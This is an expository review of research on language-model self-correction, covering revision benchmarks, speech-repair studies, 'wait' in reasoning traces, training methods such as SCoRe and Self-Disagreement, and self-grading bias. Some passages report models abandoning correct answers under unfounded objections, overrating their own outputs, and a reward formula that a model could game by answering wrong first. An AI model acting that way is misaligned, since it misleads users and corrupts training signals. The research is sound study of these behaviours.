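Accuracy scores before and after revision can hide many changes in both directions. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares correction methods on seven sets of questions. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy by 5 percentage points on GSM8K and 22 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Reflexion without external tools lowered it by 19 points on GSM8K. The GPQA gain may be misleading, because the first answers averaged 18.6%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among GPQA's usual four options. Some of those answers may have failed for reasons such as a missing or unreadable final choice, which a second attempt can fix without better reasoning.

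CorrectBench also gives both rates for one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions that would test its answer, answers them, and revises. The model corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Tie and colleagues describe this as effective correction with little misjudgement. The results are less favourable when these rates are combined with the model's initial scores, as the table below shows.

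In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler prompt, "Are you sure? Think and answer again." They tested it on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no questions. In the table, "needed" is p ÷ (1 − p), and the changes for Claude are calculated from the published rates.

| Model and questions | First accuracy (%) | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | h ÷ f | Needed | Change (points) |
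|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA | 32.3 | 31.6 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | +18.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AQuA (mathematics) | 81.3 | 36.0 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 | +0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 88.3 | 52.1 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 7.5 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, BoolQ | 79.7 | 23.1 | 7.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o, BoolQ | 84.1 | 29.0 | 11.3 | 2.6 | 5.3 | −4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BoolQ | 69.6 | 67.7 | 58.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | −20.4 |

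The hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate in every row, yet three rows show a loss. On HotpotQA, Claude had its highest hit rate and its lowest false-alarm rate of the three tasks, but it gained almost nothing because its first answers were already good. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest hit rate in the table and lost the most. Its hit rate was high because it changed most of its answers, right or wrong, and changing a wrong answer to a yes/no question always corrects it.

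Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed 81% of its answers more than six times in ten rounds of such questioning. We would expect about four changes per answer if it kept its first-round hit rate (h) of 52% and false-alarm rate (f) of 34%. These rates apparently change over a long conversation, though accuracy could still follow Yang and colleagues' formula if h and f rose in proportion.

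Some evidence suggests that models treat "Are you sure?" as a hint that they were wrong. Zhang and colleagues tracked Llama-3-8B's preference for the right answer from layer to layer and found that "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong" had very similar effects. Repeating the original question after the prompt reduced GPT-4o's false-alarm rate from 11.3% to 6.0%, but accuracy was still half a percentage point lower than without revision.

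Revision did more damage in a simulated household where the model had to carry out a series of actions. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 35% to 14%. In one case, a model had put two pillows on a sofa one at a time. On its second attempt, it tried to carry both at once, which the simulation does not allow, and failed.

### Tasks where checking is easier than answering

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) expected revision to work better when a model can check an answer against explicit conditions. Their clearest case was Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT problem lists conditions such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false," and the solver must find values that meet them all. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the list.

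On 234 SAT problems, revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answers wrong. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, but 2.1% of all its answers went from right to wrong, the highest rate of any model. That is about 6% of the answers it first had right. Some of the gain may come from better instructions, because the revision prompt told the models to check each condition and the first prompt did not. Still, the models very rarely made right answers wrong, as one would expect if they were really checking.

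Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on questions that are harder to check. On 400 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it corrected 51 wrong answers but changed 53 right answers to wrong ones. On 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge, its score rose from 11% to 13.5%. However, it lost 17 of its 22 original right answers and got 22 other questions right, which looks more like guessing again than correcting.

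Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate 23 reasoning tasks for how easy their answers are to verify. Tasks rated easier to verify gained more from revision on average, with a correlation of 0.65 (1 is a perfect match). Revision raised scores on logic puzzles by 16 points and lowered them on film recommendation by 4. Tasks that need more reasoning also gained more, with a correlation of 0.54. The ratings may share the models' biases, but the pattern is consistent with the SAT results and with Kamoi and colleagues' earlier conclusion about answers that are easy to check.

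The share of answers a model changes is a less reliable guide to whether revision helps. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 99% of its clues and its score fell, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% and its score rose.

### Why a better model can gain less

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) reports that the most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls an accuracy-correction paradox. On 500 harder GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-Chat got 94% right and fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 got 66% right and fixed 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku got 70% right and fixed 43 of 148 (29%).

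Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's errors more often involved misreading the problem or faulty logic. This is plausible, since checking the arithmetic won't reveal that the model solved the wrong problem. But the evidence for the paradox is weak. With only 30 errors, DeepSeek's true hit rate could be from 6 to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both other models.

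The break-even rule predicts that strong models will gain less from revision even if the paradox is false. Li had the models revise only their wrong answers, so the study has no false-alarm rates, but we can calculate the rate at which each model would break even. GPT-3.5's 45 corrections would outweigh the damage if it spoiled fewer than 13.6% of its 332 right answers. DeepSeek made only five corrections, so it would break even if it spoiled five of its 470 right answers, or 1.1%. If it had fixed errors at Claude's rate of 29%, the limit would still be only 1.9%. When a current model answers nearly every question in a test correctly, revision is worth using on that test only if it spoils almost none of the right answers.

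Testing only wrong answers also makes it hard to tell how well the models detected errors. GPT-3.5 judged 82% of its wrong answers to be wrong, but it might have judged most of its right answers to be wrong too. Claude recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected 29%, so it must have fixed many by solving the problem again without first identifying a mistake.

### Choosing which answers to revise

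If revision improves some answers and worsens others, a program could try to revise only the answers that would improve. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* with 29 open-weight models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, where the task is to judge whether a set of correlations supports a claim about causes. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task studied, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

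Zhang's method uses a gate, a small classifier that decides from the first answer alone whether to revise it. Its inputs include the model's confidence and whether the answer has the required format. The gate learns from examples in which revision helped or did harm. The conflict threshold in Burgess and Nozari's simulation similarly uses a signal from the first choice to decide whether a second one may replace it. The table compares the accuracy of three policies, in percent.

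| Model and task | Keep every first answer | Revise every answer | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 21.7 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

The gate worked very well for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. With Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the improvement came from revision and only 0.6 points came from the gate. Comparing the results only with the first answers would have hidden this. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the gate missed a gain of more than 27 points.

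Llama's first score of 17.4% is suspiciously low, because CorrectBench reports 81.6% for the same model on questions from the same set. Zhang's first prompt or the way the program read the answers probably lowered the score, and the second pass avoided the problem. Revision fixed 35.0% of Llama's wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. With a first score of 81.6%, those rates would have lowered the score by 9 points instead of raising it by 25.

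Zhang also had a program choose one of the three policies for each combination of model and task. In 10 of the 82 cases, the chosen policy did worse than keeping the first answers. The successes are provisional because Zhang could not confirm for every result that the test questions were separate from those used to develop the gate. The study supports the idea that a first answer sometimes contains enough information to predict whether revision will help, but it does not show that developers can add a gate without testing it on the intended task.

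A gate can also account for some mistakes being worse than others. If spoiling a right answer is λ times as bad as fixing a wrong one is good, revision is worthwhile only when h ÷ f exceeds λp ÷ (1 − p), not counting the extra computation. Zhang gives a formula of this kind but tests only λ = 1. A developer might want a much higher value in a medical setting.

### How to test a revision method

A fair test of revision starts with complete instructions for the first answer. In one writing task from the Self-Refine study, the model had to use every word in a long list, but the first prompt did not make this requirement clear. When Huang and colleagues added a clear instruction, the first drafts covered 82% of the words, and revision reduced the figure to 75%.

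The model should revise every answer, right or wrong, and the tester should count the changes in each direction. A simple check on whether the difference could be due to chance is

z = (fixed − spoiled) ÷ √(fixed + spoiled)

where a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to arise by luck. In one of Zhang's runs, the model Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed 27 answers on GSM8K and spoiled 31, which gives −0.5, so the small drop in accuracy means little. The tester should also count missing or unreadable answers separately. Otherwise a repaired format can pass for a repaired argument.

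Revision uses extra computation that could instead generate several independent answers for a majority vote. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers to GSM8K problems. A single answer scored 76.7%. The debate scored 83.0% using nine responses, but a vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%, and a vote among only three scored 82.5%. Matching the number of tokens is fairer than matching the number of responses, because critiques vary in length. On a set of competition mathematics problems in CorrectBench, Chain-of-Verification used about 2,000 tokens per problem and scored 75.0%, compared with about 800 tokens and 68.5% for a plain answer. A fair comparison would be a vote among two or three plain answers, which would use a similar number of tokens, but CorrectBench does not include one. Stav and colleagues' study,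 which has the most encouraging results for revision, does not compare it with voting either.

The answer key must stay hidden until the model has finished revising. The tester can fix the number of rounds in advance, let the model decide when to stop, or use external feedback that will be available in real use, such as whether a program passes the user's own tests. The tester should not use the key to pick the best round afterwards, either. Li's highest correction rates, 68% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Claude, are the best results from up to three rounds, and someone using the model without the answers would not know which round to trust. Using the key to choose a prompt or a gate's threshold causes the same problem, so the tester needs a separate set of questions for those choices.

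## Stopping and repairing in mid-answer, and training models to do it

Prompted revision starts from a complete answer, but people correcting themselves usually break off in mid-sentence, fix the problem and carry on. Many current models do something similar when they write "wait" partway through their reasoning and try another approach. Correcting an answer partway through, unlike writing a second draft, requires deciding when to abandon the faulty part and how to connect the new words to the old ones.

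### Where speakers stop

Levelt proposed a main interruption rule: "Stop the flow of speech immediately upon detecting the occasion of ..." "Immediately" allows for a short reaction time. The rule applies regardless of grammatical structure, so speakers should break off mid-phrase or mid-word if they notice the error there.

When Levelt's speakers corrected a wrong word, they stopped inside it 23% of the time, right after it 47% of the time, and at least a syllable later 30% of the time. In 67 of the 172 cases where they stopped inside a word, the fragment could not have been a Dutch word. One speaker who wanted "wit" (white) started to say "zwart" (black) but stopped after the "z".

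The one clear exception to the rule is that speakers tend to finish correct words. They cut off the troublesome word in 23% of repairs to errors, but in only 7% of repairs that replaced an acceptable phrase with a more fitting one. Levelt's explanation is that cutting a word off signals to the listener that it is wrong. The difference could also arise if speakers take longer to notice an imprecise word than a wrong one, but that wouldn't explain why speakers who had already talked past the trouble rarely stopped inside a later, correct word (13% of cases, against 26% for the troublesome word itself).

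### Stopping at once or waiting for the repair

Mandana Seyfeddinipur, Sotaro Kita and Peter Indefrey argued in 2008 that speakers keep talking until they have a repair ready. Carrying on avoids a silence, whereas stopping at once limits how much wrong speech the listener hears. A difficult repair should lengthen the pause after the interruption if speakers stop at once, but lengthen the speech before the interruption if they wait.

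Nooteboom and Quené, in *Testing a Theory of Repairing Segmental Speech Errors*, measured both intervals in two SLIP experiments with 230 Dutch speakers. In about 10% of the repaired errors (44 of 439), the correction began 0 milliseconds after the speaker broke off the error. These speakers must have had the correction ready when they stopped. They may have waited for it, or planned it during the reaction time between noticing the error and falling silent, as in Hartsuiker and Kolk's computer model. Nooteboom and Quené suggest that they often didn't need to plan it at all, because the right word had been competing with the wrong one all along and was still active.

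The times from error to interruption form two clusters, which Nooteboom and Quené treat as two stages of detection. They fitted two overlapping bell curves to the logarithms of the times, and the curves cross at 432 milliseconds. They attribute interruptions before that point to detection in inner speech and later ones to detection in overt speech, though the overlap means that some errors must be misclassified. The stages are about 500 milliseconds apart, much more than the roughly 200 that Hartsuiker and Kolk's model implied. Loud noise made no difference, so the later stage may not depend on hearing.

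The errors the task was designed to provoke have one strong competitor, the right word. Speakers caught 235 of these 273 errors in the early stage. Other errors, such as multiple slips, probably involve more competing words, and speakers caught only 65 of those 179 early. Speakers typically stopped after 188 milliseconds for the provoked errors and 467 milliseconds for the others.

The pause after stopping was also longer for the other errors, so difficulty lengthened both intervals. Nooteboom and Quené attribute the late stops mainly to slow detection, but accept that speakers may postpone stopping for a while if they have no repair ready. About 90% of the repairs followed a pause, so these speakers cannot usually have waited until a repair was ready before they stopped. Waiting may be more common in conversation, because these speakers had only two words to say and so had little to carry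 on with.

Nooteboom and Quené also doubt that speakers often repair an error before any of it is audible. If they did, very short times should be missing from the data, but they are present. Errors that speakers catch early mostly come out as fragments, as in "b- good beer". Many of the hesitations that Levelt classed as covert repairs may therefore have had other causes, such as trouble finding a word.

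### What "uh" and "I mean" tell a listener

Speakers often fill the gap between stopping and restarting with an editing term, such as "uh", "no" or "I mean". Levelt's speakers used one in 62% of repairs to errors but in only 28% of repairs to wording that was merely imprecise. "Nee" (no) almost always followed an error, while "dus" (thus), which implies that the previous words were true, never did. For English, Levelt cites the linguist John Du Bois, who found that speakers use "I mean" to correct an outright mistake, "rather" to give a closer wording, as in "lease, or rather, sublease my apartment", and "that is" to make clear who or what they mean.

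"Uh" is mainly a sign that the trouble is recent. Speakers used it in 33% of repairs when they stopped inside the wrong word, 24% when they stopped just after it, and 15% when they stopped later. Levelt therefore regards it less as an ordinary word than as a neutral sound people make when they stop close to the trouble.

Levelt reports in *Spontaneous Self-Repairs in Speech* that speakers said the new word with a noticeably different pitch, loudness or length from the old one in 53% of error repairs and in 19% of repairs to imprecise wording.

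### Fitting the repair to the broken sentence

The listener still has to work out how much of the old sentence remains valid. Speakers make this easier by following what Levelt calls a well-formedness rule, which compares a repair to two phrases joined by "and". Let α be everything up to the interruption and γ the repair. The repair is well formed if some words β would complete the phrase that the speaker broke off, so that the following is grammatical:

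α β and γ

"Is he seeing, er, interviewing patients?" is a good repair because "Is he seeing patients and interviewing patients?" is grammatical. "Is he seeing, er, he interviewing patients?" is a bad repair because "Is he seeing patients and he interviewing patients?" is ungrammatical. A listener would understand both repairs, so the problem with the second is its grammar. That problem depends on what comes before "he interviewing patients", since the same words are fine in "Is she, er, he interviewing patients?"

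Levelt applied the rule to 913 repairs and found only nine that sounded better than it predicted. He warns that judgements about the grammar of natural speech are unreliable, so the exact figure means little. The rule is still more informative than the older observation that speakers restart at the beginning of a phrase. Nearly all repairs start there, but so did 89% of the similar-length stretches Levelt picked at random from unrepaired speech.

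To follow such a rule, speakers must retain the structure of the sentence they abandoned. They might suspend the original plan and return to it, or they might remember their own recent words as a listener would. Levelt couldn't say which. In 92% of error repairs, speakers changed only the wrong element and reused the rest.

### "Wait" in a reasoning trace

A language model easily retains the words it abandons, because they stay in its context. When working out 7 × 8, a reasoning model might write "54. Wait, 7 × 8 is 56" in its trace (the working before its final answer). This repair is overt to the model but covert to a user who sees only the answer. "Wait" serves as an editing term for the model itself, making a correction more likely to follow, as it did in Tsui's tests of the self-correction blind spot.

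In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish corrections that respond to a visible problem, such as a contradiction, from corrections that start from doubt alone. They looked for traces that took a wrong path, corrected it and reached the right answer. In six models without special training in reasoning, fewer than 1% of traces did this, and nearly all of those corrections responded to a visible problem. Four reasoning models each produced between 622 and 755 such traces, and the correction started from doubt alone in 22 to 35% of them.

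With GPT-5 as the judge, on average only 24% of those doubts arose when the reasoning had gone wrong. The other 76% were false alarms, since nothing needed correcting. A false alarm only adds time if the model checks the correct step and keeps it, but it does harm if the model abandons that step. *Know When to Stop* (2026) uses the term "answer drift" for a trace that reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one.

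A model's uncertainty may affect its later text even before the model puts it into words, because each new token also draws on hidden states from earlier positions. In Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread", changing those states alone altered what the model said afterwards. Kim and colleagues think that written doubt matters because uncertainty can't affect later text without it. That claim is too strong, though written doubt plausibly has a much larger effect.

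To test this, Kim and colleagues took wrong answers from two Qwen3 base models, cut each off partway, and let the model continue with or without an added phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" The phrase, which did not identify any error, led to the right answer in around 15% of cases overall. When they cut answers at 90% of their original length, the models almost never recovered without the phrase. But all the original answers were wrong, so the experiment gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. Under the break-even rule, that isn't enough to show whether adding "wait" to every answer would help.

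### How often a reflection changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what reasoning models do after reaching an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems and used another language model to mark where each candidate answer appeared. Human checkers accepted 94% of the marks in a sample. The researchers defined a "reflection" as the text between one candidate and the next.

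More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. That percentage is not the success rate for fixing wrong answers, because the total includes reflections on answers that were already right, and one trace can contain many reflections. The text after the first candidate answer used 17 to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

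The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they spent longer reaching a first answer. Kang and colleagues tried stopping the trace once a few plausible candidate answers had appeared, which saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%. That saving is useful, but the loss is about as large as the total accuracy gain from reflection in many of the models.

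Their count starts at the first complete answer, so it leaves out earlier corrections. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly divides the trace at the point where the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, "wait" tends to open a new line of thought, as in "Wait, but in this case". After the jump, it mostly introduces a recheck of a solution the model has already found.

The earlier corrections seem to be more useful. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps of a trace depend on one another, reports that explicitly correcting steps during the working raised the share that were correct from 64% to 84%. The model used 20% of the corrected steps to derive a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. Most of the original steps were apparently already right, which fits the low precision that Kim and colleagues found. These corrections are also the closest to Levelt's repairs,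 since the model makes them before it finishes its answer.

### Why early training taught models not to correct

Developers can train a model to correct itself through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of texts, can use examples in which a wrong answer is followed by a right one. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts, so it can strengthen only what the model already sometimes does. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that models that handle images and text change a wrong answer to a right one within a single response too rarely to learn from it unaided.

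Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, explained why simpler training failed and introduced a method called SCoRe. The paper is now part of the subject's history, but later methods still face the problems it identified. The researchers gave the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a mathematics problem, then told it that its answer might contain an error and asked for a corrected solution. The table gives percentages of all problems.

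| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Examples of wrong answers followed by right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers repeated | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The third row shows what Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. The model learned to keep all its first answers, although the extra examples should have taught it to keep only the correct ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts had much the same result. A model can earn full reward on the training problems by learning to correct itself, or by learning the best first answer and repeating it. Repeating is easier to learn, but it doesn't help with a new problem that the model first gets wrong.

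The other obstacle is distribution shift. The mistakes in the training examples came from the model before training, but its mistakes changed as it learned. It became better at correcting the old mistakes and worse at correcting its new ones.

SCoRe avoids the shift by having the model correct answers it has just produced, and it works against collapse in two stages. Stage I rewards only the second attempt and penalises any movement of the first attempt away from what the original model would have written. The model can't raise its reward by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to make a better second one. Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

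Bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, the reward for the second attempt is 3 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Adding the reward for the first attempt gives a total of 3 for fixing an error and 2 for answering correctly twice. On this formula alone, a model could therefore increase its reward by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it. The model evidently did not learn to do so here, since its first answers improved.

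Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a gain of 15.6 percentage points, because revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 afterward. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. SCoRe mostly taught the model when to leave an answer alone, without making it repeat every answer. On programming problems, the trained model fixed many more errors, and its second attempt raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

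Both stages contributed to the gain from revision in mathematics, which fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without Stage I and to 2.6 without the bonus. With 32 answers per problem, majority voting alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the answers for corrections raised it by 10.5.

### Correcting a step and resisting a bad objection

Whereas SCoRe trains a model to revise when asked, Self-Fix Step-DPO, the method in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), trains it to stop and correct itself mid-answer. Each of its 8,416 examples contains a partial solution that ends in a wrong step, followed by two possible continuations. One flags the error and gives the right step, and the other builds on the mistake. Training makes the first continuation more likely relative to the second. An earlier stage trains the model to prefer right steps to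 wrong ones but includes no corrections.

Across seven models, the full method raised average accuracy on four tests by 0.5 to 5.2 percentage points, and much of the gain came from the first stage. Training in correction added 0.1 to 2.3 points beyond the first stage alone. It added at most 0.6 points for the newer models, which already corrected themselves more often and so may have had less to learn. Distribution shift may also have reduced the benefit, because the wrong steps came from an existing data set rather than from the model being trained.

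The most recent follow-up, *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), tests how models respond to objections. Two models answered 327 questions, and each answer was confronted with the reasoning of 17 challengers, most of them other models. Both models often gave in, whether or not the challenger was right. Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer only 53% of the time when it had started out right and the challenger was wrong, and 84% of the time when it had started out wrong and the challenger was right. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 25% and 93%.

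In Abbasloo and Cheng's method, Self-Disagreement, a model answers a question, writes an objection to its answer in a separate context, judges whether the objection is correct, and then answers again. The model isn't shown the right answer while it writes the objection. An automatic check against the answer key awards 1 point for a right first answer, 0.4 for judging the objection correctly, and usually 1 for a right final answer. It deducts 0.5 for abandoning a right answer or rejecting a right correction.

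Suppose the model answers 56 to 7 × 8 and then argues for 54. It gets 2.4 points if it keeps its original answer and 0.5 if it switches. If it answers 54 and then argues for 56, it gets 1.4 points for switching and −0.5 for keeping its original answer. The right choice scores 1.9 points more in both cases, so the reward doesn't push the model towards either keeping or changing its answer. A model that starts with the right answer and keeps it also scores higher than one that accepts a sound correction.

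The trained versions gave up fewer correct answers than the comparison versions when challenged by eleven leading models, by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 36 for Gemma-2. None of these challengers was used in training, and the trained versions' first answers did not get worse. Training without the content of the objections reduced the improvement by roughly half to two thirds, so the models learned from the arguments and not only from the fact of disagreement.

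Abbasloo and Cheng also retrained both models with SCoRe. The retrained models gave better first answers but still gave up correct ones at close to the original rate. Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe for a different situation, in which the second attempt follows a general instruction rather than a counterargument. But the result suggests that learning when to keep an answer in one setting does not necessarily carry over to another. These tests don't show whether Self-Disagreement helps a model notice its own errors when nobody objects.

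### Training on answers without doubt

Models can also lose the habit of writing "wait" and using it well. Kim and colleagues instructed several models to reason without expressing uncertainty, collected 800 correct solutions from each, and fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. Every model got worse, even though it was trained only on correct solutions.

The largest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, fell from 80.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024, or from 24 correct answers out of 30 to 13. The 7B version fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. Three models not specialised for reasoning started at 13 to 17% and ended at 3 to 10%.

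The missing doubt was probably not the only difference. The instruction may also have made the solutions shorter, and problems a model can solve without hesitating are likely to be easier. In a more direct test, Kim and colleagues prevented two models from producing words such as "wait", "maybe" and "hmm", without extra training. Accuracy dropped by around 10%, partly because the models sometimes found other ways to express doubt.

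These losses seem hard to reconcile with how rarely reflections change an answer. One explanation is that doubt mostly helps before the first complete answer, a stage Kang and colleagues' count doesn't include. Their training experiment supports this. They fine-tuned models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on traces with six candidates scored about 4 percentage points higher than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the difference, and later corrections for only 0.3.

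### When self-distillation removes doubt

This effect can occur even when nobody asks for confident text. In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher gets extra information, such as a worked solution, and the student learns to imitate the teacher without that information. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how a 7B reasoning model's answers to 100 difficult problems changed with the information it was given.

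| Shown with the problem | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that has just read the solution has little need to write "wait". A student model trained to copy this style learns to sound certain without having the information that would justify certainty.

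The self-distillation study also includes the comparison missing from the experiment with 800 confident solutions. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7B model on 800 correct answers it had written without help, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell only from 54.8% to 51.0%. When they instead used 800 correct answers it had written with the solution in view, accuracy fell to 20.2%. Training on its own text therefore doesn't explain the larger drop. The guided answers were both much shorter and more confident, so this comparison can't separate the effects of length and confidence.

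Self-distillation can also work token by token. The student writes an answer y to a problem x, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the teacher, which has also seen a solution c:

Loss = Σ_t KL( P(· | x, y before t) ‖ P(· | x, c, y before t) )

KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. Self-distillation with the full solution as c reduced the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward for right answers, raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%, and the model expressed a little more doubt. When Kim and colleagues added a penalty for words of doubt to that reinforcement learning, answers became shorter and accuracy fell. The drop was smaller than under self-distillation, but it is the best evidence that losing the doubt causes some of the loss in accuracy.

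Some doubt is unnecessary. Qwen3-8B started with even more doubt, and ordinary reinforcement learning removed some of it while accuracy on new problems stayed largely stable. In other work, self-distillation has made answers shorter and more accurate in chemistry, tool use and programming. The chemistry questions came from only six types of problem, and the same 131 programming problems were used for training and testing. A model that keeps getting the same kinds of task can learn what to do and has less need for doubt.

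To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues varied the number of mathematics problems in training. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on those problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind reinforcement learning. It hurt performance on new problems at every training-set size, and most at the smallest. Self-distillation is therefore risky unless later tasks will closely resemble the training tasks.

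Kim and colleagues also got better results when they kept the original model as the teacher than when they updated the teacher, even slowly, along with the student. With updates, a student that has become more confident makes the teacher more confident, and the next round of training then makes the student more confident still.

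## Letting a model grade its own drafts

After a repair, a correction loop needs a way to tell whether the new version is better. The easiest grader to use is the model that wrote both versions, but it may reward text for sounding right. Speech researchers have long disagreed about a similar problem.

### Slips that happen to be words

A speaker who swaps the first sounds of "barn door" says "darn bore", two real words. The same swap turns "bad game" into "gad bame", which is nonsense. Sound errors form real words more often than nonwords, a tendency called the lexical bias effect. Nooteboom and Quené (2008), in *Self-monitoring and feedback*, pooled eight experiments that provoked such swaps, mostly with the SLIP task. Speakers completed 234 swaps that made words and 132 that made nonwords.

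Bernard Baars, Michael Motley and Donald MacKay proposed in 1975 that speakers check whether their inner speech consists of real words. Such a check stops "gad bame" but passes "darn bore", although both are equally wrong. It would also explain why the bias toward real-word slips disappeared in their experiment when the list contained only nonwords, since the check would then be useless.

Gary Dell and others explain the effect without a monitor. In their account, sounds send activation back to words during production. If the sounds of "bore" become active by mistake, they activate the word "bore", which strengthens those sounds. The sounds of "bame" get no such support because "bame" isn't a word. Errors therefore favour real words before any monitoring takes place, but this account doesn't easily explain why the effect should depend on the surrounding list.

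*Articulatory Evidence for Feedback and Competition in Speech Production* (McMillan, Corley and Lickley, 2009) recounts that later experiments gave mixed results on the list effect, and that one found the bias even in lists of nonwords. McMillan and colleagues also recorded where speakers' tongues touched an artificial palate. The tongue moved closer to the position for the wrong sound when that sound would have made a real word, as feedback predicts. In *More on Lexical Bias*, Nozari and Dell (2009) had people deliberately suppress nonwords and found that this took about 300 milliseconds. They concluded that speakers rarely, if ever, do this in daily life.

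The pooled counts suggest that both accounts are partly right. Speakers broke off 172 of the 406 swaps that would have made words (42%) and 177 of the 309 that would have made nonwords (57%), as one would expect if they were checking for real words. But they also began fewer nonword errors than word errors. Feedback would explain that difference, although speakers may have silently repaired some nonwords before saying anything. Nooteboom and Quené likewise conclude that the bias comes from both feedback and self-monitoring.

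### Higher marks for the same mistake

For a language model, the equivalent of "is this a word?" might be "does this read well?" A wrong answer can pass that test easily. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, looked for this in six models that are now long out of date. They defined self-bias as the average amount by which a model overrates its own output:

Bias = (1 ÷ n) Σ_i (model's score for output i − true score of output i)

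The models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, wrote short texts that had to include about 30 given words, and solved mathematics problems. In translation, a perfect sentence scored 0. Each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. A bias of 10 means that the model's scores were too high by the equivalent of two major errors per sentence. Each model criticised and revised its output for up to ten rounds, much as in Self-Refine, and a revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a higher score.

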